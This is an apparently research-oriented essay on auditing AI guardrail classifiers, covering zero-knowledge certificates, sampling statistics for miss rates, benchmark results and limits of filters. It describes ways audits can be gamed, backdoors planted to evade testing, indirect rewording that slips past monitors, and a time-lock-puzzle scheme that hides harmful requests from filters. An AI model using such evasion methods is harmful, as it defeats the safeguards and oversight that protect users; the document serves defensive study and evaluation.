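All of these checks require the weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system meant to let a deployer prove a guarantee about a region while keeping the weights secret. It covers every layer of the network, but the networks are small.

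PANDA mainly proves local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same verdict for every input within a distance ε of a given input x₀. Fairness claims, such as a lender's claim that gender doesn't affect its credit scores, can take a similar form.

To find a lower bound on the score over a region, the deployer runs an established algorithm called CROWN. It replaces each non-linear step in the network with two straight lines, one that never goes above the true function and one that never goes below it. For example, if a step computes max(0, z) and z is between −1 and 3, the function lies between the lines z and 0.75z + 0.75. Replacing every non-linear step this way gives linear bounds on the whole network, so the deployer can use the same corner calculation as for the last layer to get a lower bound on the final score.

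This bound can be too loose. In the example, the lower line allows values down to −1, although max(0, z) is never negative. CROWN can therefore fail to certify a region that the classifier handles correctly, whereas a box in the last layer fails only if it contains a point below the threshold.

The deployer runs CROWN's search for good lines privately, commits to the weights and the lines, and proves only that the lines are valid and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct. Proving every step of the search would be slow, and checking the lines takes much less work than finding them.

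A line is valid only if it stays on the right side of the function over a whole interval, which contains infinitely many points. Zhong and colleagues reduce this to checking four points. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and the S-shaped functions used in neural networks have any given slope in at most two places. The proof also has to hide which of those two places lie inside the interval, because revealing this would leak information about the weights. Zhong and colleagues hide it by using a product of two terms that is non-negative in every permitted case.

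They measured the following times on a single processor core, with each proof covering the region around one input.

| Network | Proving | Checking | CROWN without a proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, 2 layers of width 128 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 0.0001 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of width 1,024, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 0.44 s | 17 MB |
| The same, with an S-shaped function (tanh) | 334 s | 14.3 s | 0.46 s | 32 MB |
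| Fairness benchmark, layers of width 8 and 2 | 35 s | 1.2 s | 0.00001 s | 4 MB |

ReLU is the function max(0, z). The digit networks in the table have about 2.9 million weights, over 10,000 times as many as in the networks that FairProof, the earlier system for such claims, could handle. FairProof took 66 seconds on the fairness benchmark. On the smallest digit network, four of FairProof's five attempts ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory.

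The medical network is the closest of these to a guardrail, since it sorts patients' questions into high and low risk. But it is too small to process raw text, so another program first has to turn each question into numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. CROWN certified only 54 of the 100 medical cases, and 3 of 100 for a similar network that distinguishes human writers from robots.

This kind of proof is not yet feasible for a typical guardrail. Na's plain classifier, which is small for a guardrail, has about 136 times as many weights as the largest network that Zhong and colleagues tested. It is also a transformer, and PANDA handles only plain feed-forward networks. A deployer could use PANDA on a probe with a few layers of its own, but the proof would again start from the main model's internal numbers.

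The PANDA code that produced these timings does not hide the weights, because Zhong and colleagues used simpler versions of the cryptographic components. They estimate that versions that hide the weights would multiply the proving time by a small constant, and they warn against using the current code to protect a confidential model.

They have also not shown that rounding the numbers preserves the guarantee. They tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had certified, and it accepted all of them. This test could reveal valid claims that PANDA wrongly rejects, but not false claims that it wrongly accepts, which are the errors an auditor worries about. Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, handles rounding with a proven guarantee, but according to Zhong and colleagues it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

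*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) splits the deployer's weights and the auditor's input into random-looking shares, so the two can check robustness by running CROWN together without either seeing the other's secrets. An auditor could keep its prompts secret and reuse them, which PANDA doesn't allow because x₀ is public. The check takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds.

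However, the method assumes that both parties follow the rules. A dishonest deployer could supply the weights of a better classifier than the one it uses. The auditor also learns the exact bound, so it could choose tiny regions to obtain nearly exact scores and start to work out the weights.

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) replaces exact verification with random sampling and proves the network's output at each sampled point. Sampling takes less work but can miss small regions that score too low. In the two-number example, about 2.5% of the box scores below 0.8, and 100 random points have a 92% chance of hitting that part at least once. With hundreds of coordinates, a low-scoring corner can be such a tiny fraction of the box that no feasible number of points would find it.

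### Building the box inside a secret model

A deployer with a secret guardrail would need to combine the two approaches and prove in zero knowledge that the committed classifier blocks a box of harmful prompts in its last layer. Proving that the whole box is blocked would be the easy part. For each coordinate, the deployer commits to a number mᵢ and proves that it is no greater than either wᵢlᵢ or wᵢuᵢ. It then proves that the sum of these numbers plus b is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the total at which the score equals the threshold.

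In the example, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = −0.5, so the sum is 1, which is above the 0.85 needed for a threshold of 0.7. The deployer doesn't have to prove it found the true minimum, because choosing smaller numbers would only make its claim harder to prove. A classifier with 768 coordinates would need 1,537 comparisons, whereas running BERT takes tens of millions of multiplications per token.

It is much harder to show that the box is the right one. A deployer could pick a box in which both x₁ and x₂ lie between 10 and 11. The lowest total would be 20 − 11 + 0.5 = 9.5, which gives a score above 0.9999. The proof would be valid even if no text had a vector in that box. Publishing the bounds wouldn't help, because outsiders can't compute a prompt's vector without the weights. Publishing them would also reveal something about the hidden network.

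The deployer would therefore have to prove that the committed classifier maps each of the 10,000 named prompts to a vector inside the box. At the speeds Liang and colleagues estimate, these 10,000 proofs of inference would take about two days on one data-centre GPU for a classifier the size of BERT, and between one and two weeks for one the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The deployer would also have to prove that it chose the axes by the agreed method, which requires some large matrix multiplications but far less computation than the inference proofs.

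The parts needed to build a region certificate for a guardrail classifier with secret weights exist, but no published system appears to have combined them. Liang and colleagues keep a model's intermediate values secret while proving its results. *NANOZK* commits to the output of every layer, so a further proof could take the commitment to the last vector and show that each coordinate lies within the bounds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) similarly ties hidden weights to committed intermediate values.

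The closest related system is *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), which is designed for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a public language model behaves. It considers a publisher who wants to keep part of an adapter secret, and users who fear that the adapter contains a backdoor where their safety monitor can't detect it. The publisher builds the adapter to read only the information that the monitor covers, and proves this in zero knowledge. Producing a proof takes 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it takes at most about a third of a second.

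This is fast because the monitor depends only on the public model, so users can compute it themselves. The publisher has to prove only one equation about the secret weights. Dahlem and Vieira note that if the publisher proposed its own monitor, it would also have to prove how that monitor relates to the committed weights. A box inside a secret classifier would require the same kind of proof.

A deployer could borrow this design by using a public model for all the earlier layers and keeping only the last layer secret. The auditor would run the harmful prompts through the public part, build the box, and ask for a proof about the last layer alone. This would avoid the 10,000 proofs of inference and would suit a secret probe on an open model such as Gemma.

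It would also give up most of the secrecy. A last layer for 768 coordinates has only 769 secret numbers, which an attacker could recover from the exact scores of 769 suitable prompts. Recovering them from block-or-pass verdicts would take many more queries, but the attacker could do the rest of the work offline.

Trusted hardware would be the fastest option for a deployer that wants to keep every layer secret. An enclave could run the 10,000 prompts, build the box by a published method, check the corner and sign the result. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for a protected H100, 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens would take about 27 minutes. The auditor would have to trust the hardware, and the certificate would still cover only the last layer.

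## When does a passed audit say anything about inputs that were not tested?

Random sampling can also support conclusions about untested prompts, without anyone having to define a region. If an auditor draws prompts at random from a large source, the classifier's miss rate on the sample estimates its miss rate on the whole source. The estimate is valid only if the deployer could not fit the classifier to the sample, and a zero-knowledge proof cannot show that on its own.

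### Two miss rates

Call the committed classifier h, the audit set S, and the source of the prompts D. The audit measures

ℓ̂(h) = (harmful prompts in S that h misses) / (harmful prompts in S).

Customers care about ℓ(h), the probability that h misses a fresh harmful prompt from D. The fictional deployer's proof of 30 misses in 3,000 establishes that ℓ̂(h), the miss rate on the tested prompts, is 1%, but the proof would be just as valid if ℓ(h) were 60%.

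*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, also makes this distinction for AI tests in general. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on a wider population of similar questions.

The two rates can differ widely if the deployer knows the audit set in advance. Luck and colleagues produced a fall from over 99% to under 30% this way, and found that six of nine published certification schemes are at least partly vulnerable to the attack. Three of the six are vulnerable only under certain conditions, such as when the auditor uses a public dataset.

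The extreme figures come from decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network trained on American employment data averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data, so its error rate was 2.7 times as high on fresh data. Guardrails are neural networks, so this smaller gap is probably the better guide to how they would perform, though Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary.

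### Commit first, then sample

Luck and colleagues propose keeping the usual proof but fixing the order of the steps. The auditor draws the audit set from D independently, and only after the deployer has published its commitment. The auditor never reuses an audit set, because the deployer has already seen its prompts.

Luck and colleagues also define what a certificate should guarantee when the claim is about D. Suppose the deployer claims that ℓ(h) is at most 1%. If the auditor set the pass mark at 30 misses in 3,000, a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would fail about 45% of audits by chance. A higher pass mark reduces these failures but also passes some classifiers that are slightly worse than claimed. The definition therefore uses three levels: the claimed rate t, a pass mark of t + δ, and a limit of t + 2δ. A classifier at or below t should nearly always pass, and one above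 t + 2δ should nearly always fail. Between t and t + 2δ, either result is possible.

Let p₁ be the highest chance that the test fails a classifier that satisfies the claim, and p₂ the highest chance that it passes a classifier beyond the limit. By their main theorem, an honest deployer with a true claim fails the audit with probability at most p₁. A dishonest deployer whose classifier is beyond the limit passes with probability at most about p₂, plus the negligible chance of forging the zero-knowledge proof.

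If each commitment matches only one classifier, the classifier is fixed before the auditor draws any prompts, so the draw is independent of it and ordinary sampling statistics apply. Practical commitments are slightly weaker because a second matching classifier may exist, even though nobody can feasibly find it. To cover this case, the theorem's proof uses a hypothetical second run of the same deployer on another random audit set. If the deployer passes both times with the same classifier, that classifier is very probably within the limit. If it passes with two different classifiers, it has broken the commitment, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

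The theorem assumes nothing about how the deployer built the classifier or what data it used, but it does assume that the auditor is honest. If the auditor leaked the prompts to the deployer beforehand or picked easy ones, the result would be worthless to customers.

One of the schemes that resisted the attack, by Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, used this order. The model's owner commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both pay a deposit before the client reveals the test set. An owner who then fails to prove the promised accuracy loses the deposit. The scheme came with no guarantee about untested inputs, but the sampling argument could probably provide one if the client chose the test set at random.

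### How many prompts an audit needs

The earlier 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.4%, based on 30 misses in 3,000 fresh prompts, excludes true miss rates that would make a count that high or that low unlikely. A sample of 3,000 would contain 30 or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.68%, and 30 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 1.42%.

If the classifier missed none of the 3,000 prompts, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A classifier with miss rate p gets a perfect score with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than that. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n prompts bounds the miss rate at 3/n at the same confidence level. Supporting a claim of at most one miss in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 fresh harmful prompts with no misses.

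Luck and colleagues use a more general tool, Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the chance that a sample of n items gives an estimate that is wrong by δ or more:

Pr(|ℓ̂(h) − ℓ(h)| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and δ to 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 prompts. The number is this large because the inequality has to hold for every possible miss rate, including 50%, where samples vary most. Samples vary much less at low rates, so 8 misses in 800 prompts give an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 2.0%.

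In their worked example, Luck and colleagues use either 10,000 items with δ = 0.02 or 40,000 items with δ = 0.01, which keeps both p₁ and p₂ below 0.1%. These settings give a rather weak test for a guardrail. If the deployer claims a miss rate of 1%, an audit with 10,000 harmful prompts would have a pass mark of 3% and could rule out only rates above 5%. But the theorem works with any test whose error probabilities the auditor can bound, so the auditor can calculate those probabilities exactly. In every row of the table, a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% passes at least 99.9% of the time, and a classifier with a true miss rate above the one in the last column passes at most 0.1% of the time.

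| Fresh harmful prompts | Calculation | Most misses allowed | Miss rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Exact | 48 | Above 2.4% |
| 10,000 | Hoeffding | 300 | Above 5% |
| 10,000 | Exact | 132 | Above 1.7% |
| 40,000 | Hoeffding | 800 | Above 3% |
| 40,000 | Exact | 463 | Above 1.3% |

An exact test on 3,000 prompts rules out more than Hoeffding's inequality does on 40,000. This matters because every prompt needs its own proof of inference. At the speeds Liang and colleagues estimate for a classifier with over a billion weights, 40,000 prompts would take 19 to 27 days on one graphics processor, and 3,000 would take less than two and a half days.

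All these figures assume that the auditor draws each prompt independently. If the auditor writes 300 prompts and rewords each ten times, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 300. Three misses in 300 give an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%, and the same wide interval applies to any single category of harm with only 300 prompts in the audit set.

### Where fresh prompts come from

The theorem lets the auditor choose any D they can sample from. Live traffic that arrives after the commitment seems ideal, because the deployer can't have trained the classifier on prompts that nobody had written yet. It works well for measuring false alarms, since an auditor can label a random sample of ordinary prompts and count how many of the harmless ones the classifier blocked.

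Misses are much harder to find this way. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, the classifier passes about 994,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful. An auditor who read 10,000 of the passed prompts at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one miss. Reading only the blocked prompts wouldn't help, because none of them are misses.

Auditors will therefore usually have to write harmful prompts or generate them with a language model. Even if the deployer knows their method and has trained the classifier on a million prompts made the same way, the measured miss rate is valid for new prompts made that way, provided the deployer hasn't seen the audit prompts. But the classifier could be much worse on prompts from other sources, so an auditor who reports a miss rate should also report how they obtained the prompts.

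Customers may also want evidence that the auditor didn't pick easy prompts. An auditor could collect 100,000 labelled harmful prompts and publish a hash of each. Once the deployer had committed to its classifier, several parties would jointly produce a random seed, as in the visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues discuss, and the seed would select 3,000 of the prompts. Anyone allowed to see those prompts could check them against the hashes. The other 97,000 would stay secret, enough for 32 more audits of the same size. The auditor would have to protect the collection, because a leak would invalidate all later audits.

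A public body could also hold the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot access. Researchers can contribute new datasets. But developers must submit their models for testing, which a deployer that wants to keep its weights secret may be unwilling to do.

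### What updates do to the figures

Every update to the classifier needs a new audit, because a change that affects few prompts overall can affect a large share of the harmful ones. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on only one in 10,000 prompts, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. If all the disagreements are on harmful prompts, the update has changed the verdict on a tenth of the harmful prompts.

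Suppose the deployer updates its classifier every month, and the auditor reports a 95% interval each time. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 intervals is wrong is about 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by 12 and allow each audit an error probability of about 0.4%. This widens the interval for 30 misses in 3,000 only slightly, from 0.7–1.4% to about 0.6–1.6%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar division to AI agents that modify themselves, and requires developers to freeze each candidate before anyone collects the new sample.

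Data are the main expense, since 12 audits of this size use up 36,000 fresh harmful prompts a year. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of one percentage point, 12 versions would need about 370,000, based on the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). The formula gives the number of items needed for T versions as T × ln(2T/α)/(2δ²), where α is the overall chance of error and δ is the margin.

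An auditor can reduce the total by reusing a hidden audit set and telling the deployer only whether each version passed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) explains why this works. Twelve audits can produce at most 2¹² = 4,096 sequences of passes and failures. If the deployer's choices depend only on its starting model and those results, it can end up with at most 4,096 different final versions. The auditor accounts for all of them by dividing the allowed error probability by 4,096. Because n grows only logarithmically as this probability shrinks, a single set of about 60,000 prompts is enough for the whole year.

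This method fails if the deployer sees the prompts, so it won't work with an ordinary zero-knowledge proof. It could work in an enclave, but the enclave would have to release less information than in the earlier example. The two error counts in that example carry up to 25 bits. With 12 such releases, there would be so many possible histories that the same argument would require over a million prompts, and it would be easier to collect fresh prompts for each audit.

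Song and colleagues check robustness with secure multi-party computation, a joint calculation on hidden data. This method would also keep the prompts secret, but on its own it doesn't stop a deployer from submitting a better classifier for the audit than the one it runs. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) prevent this by giving each client a cryptographic receipt that links a prediction to the model that made it. The client can later request an audit, which proceeds only if the model matches the receipt. The paper's threat model assumes that at least one of the computers doing the joint calculation is honest.

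It is less clear how much damage reusing tests does in practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites studies of the heavily reused ImageNet image collection and Kaggle competitions, which found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But it also reports experiments by Sun and colleagues on self-improving AI systems, where up to 20.7% of the updates that existing evaluation methods approved were false promotions. A method with a guaranteed error rate reduced this to zero. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are reassuring about developers who want their models to work well on new data. A deployer that mainly wants to pass the audit has a reason to exploit reuse, so an auditor should plan for the worst case.

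### Trying again and stopping early

A deployer that fails an audit can alter its classifier slightly, publish a new commitment and ask for another audit. Suppose the pass mark is 30 misses in 3,000 and the true miss rate stays at 1.5%. The deployer would have only about a 1% chance of passing each audit, but over 20 audits, each with fresh prompts, it would have about a 20% chance of passing at least once. It could get the same result by committing to 20 nearly identical classifiers and advertising only the one that passed. The auditor therefore has to count failed attempts when dividing up the error probability, and customers need to know how many there were.

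Auditors can mislead themselves in a similar way by checking results as they come in and stopping when the rate looks good. Ordinary confidence intervals assume the auditor chose the sample size in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that practitioners often use as few as 10 to 50 test cases and decide along the way what to test and when to stop. It proposes a betting-based framework that stays valid under these conditions.

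A simple bet shows the principle. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the classifier misses at least 2% of harmful prompts. Each prompt that the classifier catches multiplies the money by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and each miss halves it. If the true miss rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.98 × (0.99/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to make a profit. If the true rate is higher, the auditor should expect a loss. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, whenever the auditor decides to stop. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 2%.

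A classifier that catches everything reaches the required level of evidence after 296 prompts, and one with a true miss rate of 1% takes about 960 on average. The multipliers depend only on how many prompts were caught and missed, so the deployer could prove the counts for each batch of 100 prompts without revealing which ones got through. An auditor could then stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, which would save fresh prompts and proving time.

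### Planted behaviour

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that testing will not find. They also prove that in some kinds of network, even someone with the weights cannot detect it.

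The bound on the average miss rate still holds if the maker has tampered with the classifier, because the sampling argument applies to any committed classifier. If hidden behaviour made the classifier miss 5% of the harmful prompts in D, an audit with 3,000 fresh prompts would almost certainly find a miss rate well above 1%. The behaviour can go undetected only if the inputs that trigger it are rare in D. For example, a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the audit set.

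The audit cannot guarantee how the classifier will treat any particular prompt, or prompts chosen by someone who knows the trigger. The classifier could miss every prompt chosen that way, and its proved miss rate on D would still be correct. Collecting more prompts is impractical because an auditor would need about three million to have a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger, and might not recognise it among the ordinary misses.

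Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the deployer prove that it ran a standard training procedure with random numbers it did not control. This would help when a customer pays someone else only for computing power. They think it is much harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, as a deployer does when it designs its own guardrail.

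## How much real-world harm does a proved classifier stop?

Suppose the fictional deployer commits to its classifier, the auditor then draws fresh prompts, and a sound proof shows a miss rate of 1%. Ignoring the confidence interval, this claim holds for new prompts from the auditor's source. How much it implies about harmful use in general depends on coverage, the share of real harmful use that the claim applies to.

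If coverage is 70%, the classifier catches 99% of that part, which is 69.3% of all harmful traffic. The proof doesn't limit what happens to the other 30%. If the classifier misses all of it, the overall catch rate is 69.3%, and if it catches all of it, 99.3%. With coverage c, a proved miss rate m and an unknown catch rate u on the rest, the overall catch rate is

c(1 − m) + (1 − c)u.

Cutting the proved miss rate to 0.1% would move the range only to 69.9–99.9%, but raising coverage to 90% would narrow it to 89.1–99.1%. An auditor with extra money should therefore look for new kinds of harmful prompt before collecting more examples of the known kinds.

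Coverage is hard to estimate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls the set of harmful intents "unknowable in advance". A deployer can study the abuse it has caught, but that sample leaves out the abuse its filters missed.

### Whose definition of harm?

A prompt that the classifier passes counts as a miss only if somebody labelled it harmful. If the auditor's policy doesn't mention stalking, the auditor will label a request for help with stalking as harmless, and passing it will count as correct.

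Policies differ a good deal. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, researchers still don't fully agree on how to define categories of harm, although several large developers now refer to a shared list from the industry group MLCommons. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and had to relabel everything, because the datasets used different names for similar harms and some had no categories. Three models labelled each item independently, and human annotators handled the disagreements.

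A guardrail that does well under one policy can do badly under another. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested guardrails on a 23-category policy from the gaming company Roblox. Some scored below 30% on F1, a measure that is high only if both precision and recall are high. Roblox's own guardrail did well, but Roblox also wrote the test. Certificates have the same limitation, since the regions that Kezins and colleagues drew covered only toxicity as represented in one dataset.

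### Guardrails outside their benchmarks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

The two sets are not directly comparable, however, because about 500 of the published prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that passes nearly everything would score much better on the published set, even if it handled harmful prompts equally well in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this using Young's totals. The ranges in those columns cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

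| Guardrail | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

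Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 points disappears because it caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Jin and colleagues measured a 54% catch rate on ordinary conversations. The three guardrails with the best published scores did get worse, and Qwen3Guard went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three. If the fictional classifier caught a third of the harmful traffic outside its audit, its overall catch rate would be about 79%.

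Young suspects some guardrails were trained on the published prompts, but acknowledges the fall could have other causes. Young's team wrote the new prompts in styles they expected to succeed, and the set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the new prompts include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and many people would call that question harmless.

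The most detailed evidence on languages comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). It started with questions from health workers, lawyers, teachers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote a short set of rules for each question, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated both into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eight guardrails tested.

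| Guardrail | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The largest fall, from 95.1 to 52.0, overstates the problem for deployers, who can keep the rules in English whatever language their users write in. The same guardrail scored 81.5 with English rules. Translation errors may also explain part of the decline. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues relied on an automatic quality score for the rest. PolyGuard's steady scores are not reassuring, because they were already low in English.

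An auditor has to test each language separately, because the weakest one may be English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the refusals of main models, without separate filters, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guardrail, states that English benchmarks "cannot certify" how a classifier behaves in other languages. It reports average F1 scores of 86.1 and 88.0 over 17 languages for its two models.

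The input format also matters. AI agents produce long records of actions and messages to other agents, which look very different from chat prompts. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a small guardrail on several such formats and reports that the guardrail also handles formats that were not in its training data, but warns that these results do not guarantee safety in other deployments. A proof based on 3,000 chat prompts provides even less assurance about how a classifier will perform on an agent's records.

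### Misses that matter more than others

The main model would refuse some harmful requests anyway, so whether the classifier catches them doesn't change how much harm occurs. An ordinary miss rate still gives these requests the same weight as ones the main model would answer.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separated the two. The study used 647 harmful requests in English, each written in three versions that differed in how openly they stated the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, the main model, answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest version and 340 in their most indirect one. Karne then tested seven monitors, including text guardrails and probes, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows results for five of them on the indirect versions.

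| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| Probe on Gemma (attention type) | 71% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |

All seven monitors did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Karne attributes this to the main model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to fail on the same requests. Indirect requests still drew harmful answers. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when indirect, two automated graders agreed that 86% had received at least one harmful answer. The main experiments used one main model, although the pattern also appeared with a second.

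This could change what the fictional deployer's 1% miss rate means. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests (9.3%) in their original wording. At that rate, the main model would answer about 278 of the audit's 3,000 harmful prompts. If all 30 misses were among those 278, the filter would miss 11% of the prompts that the model would otherwise answer and stop the other 89%. An auditor could ask for a separate count of the prompts that the model would answer, but the deployer would have to supply the model's answers with the filter switched off.

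The miss rate also changes when users change how they write. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of Karne's blunt requests and 40% of the indirect ones. At those rates, it would miss about 4% of harmful traffic if 5% of that traffic were indirect and the rest blunt, and about 30% if half were indirect.

A deployer can correct for some changes of this kind. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that sort users' queries by intent and decline to answer when unsure. When irrelevant queries rose to 30% of traffic, one system's precision fell to 75.3%. Adjusting for the new mix restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. The problem is worse when queries look the same but the correct answer has changed, as when a harmless word becomes slang for a drug. The deployer can't detect this from the queries alone and needs fresh labels. In the study, when the change was large enough,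 the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A miss rate is an average, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would pass is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same prompt 100 times would normally produce the same verdict each time, so it would be little better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each verdict what to try next does better than the 63% chance of success that 100 independent attempts would give. Ten successes would take about 1,000 independent attempts on average, but if the first success reveals a reusable wording, the next nine may take only a few tries each. Anyone who sees that wording on a forum can skip the search.

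For similar reasons, a deployer cannot multiply the miss rates of two filters to get their combined miss rate. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. At a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 softened requests, and the best single monitor let through 116.

Account bans limit how many prompts an attacker can try. If the deployer bans an account after five blocked prompts, an attacker who guesses at random has about a 5% chance of getting a prompt through before losing the account, and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. Identity checks make those accounts harder to obtain. Monitoring can also reveal a wording that got through, and the deployer can then train the classifier to block it.

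*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that does all of this and updates its classifiers every 24 hours. Frequent updates help security but complicate proofs, because auditing each version on 3,000 fresh harmful prompts would use up over a million prompts a year.

Bans and monitoring help less if no single request looks suspicious. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that people can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, and argues that detecting this requires memory across requests and accounts. If each prompt is labeled on its own, a classifier that passes every part makes no mistake, so its proved miss rate could be zero even though it lets the whole project through.

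### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some main models no fast prompt filter can work. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the main model and cannot see the model's weights, though the filter's developer may query the model during training. The filter must also pass nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless prompts, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

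The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, however many processors the solver has. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. For r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the sequence runs 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With two very large primes and a huge t, the puzzle's creator can still take the shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

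In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally help the model pick its words. The main model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

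A filter that blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts from that source would therefore block only about 0.5% of the disguised ones, a miss rate of about 99.5%. An ordinary audit set would contain no disguised prompts, so the deployer could still truthfully prove a miss rate of 1% on that set.

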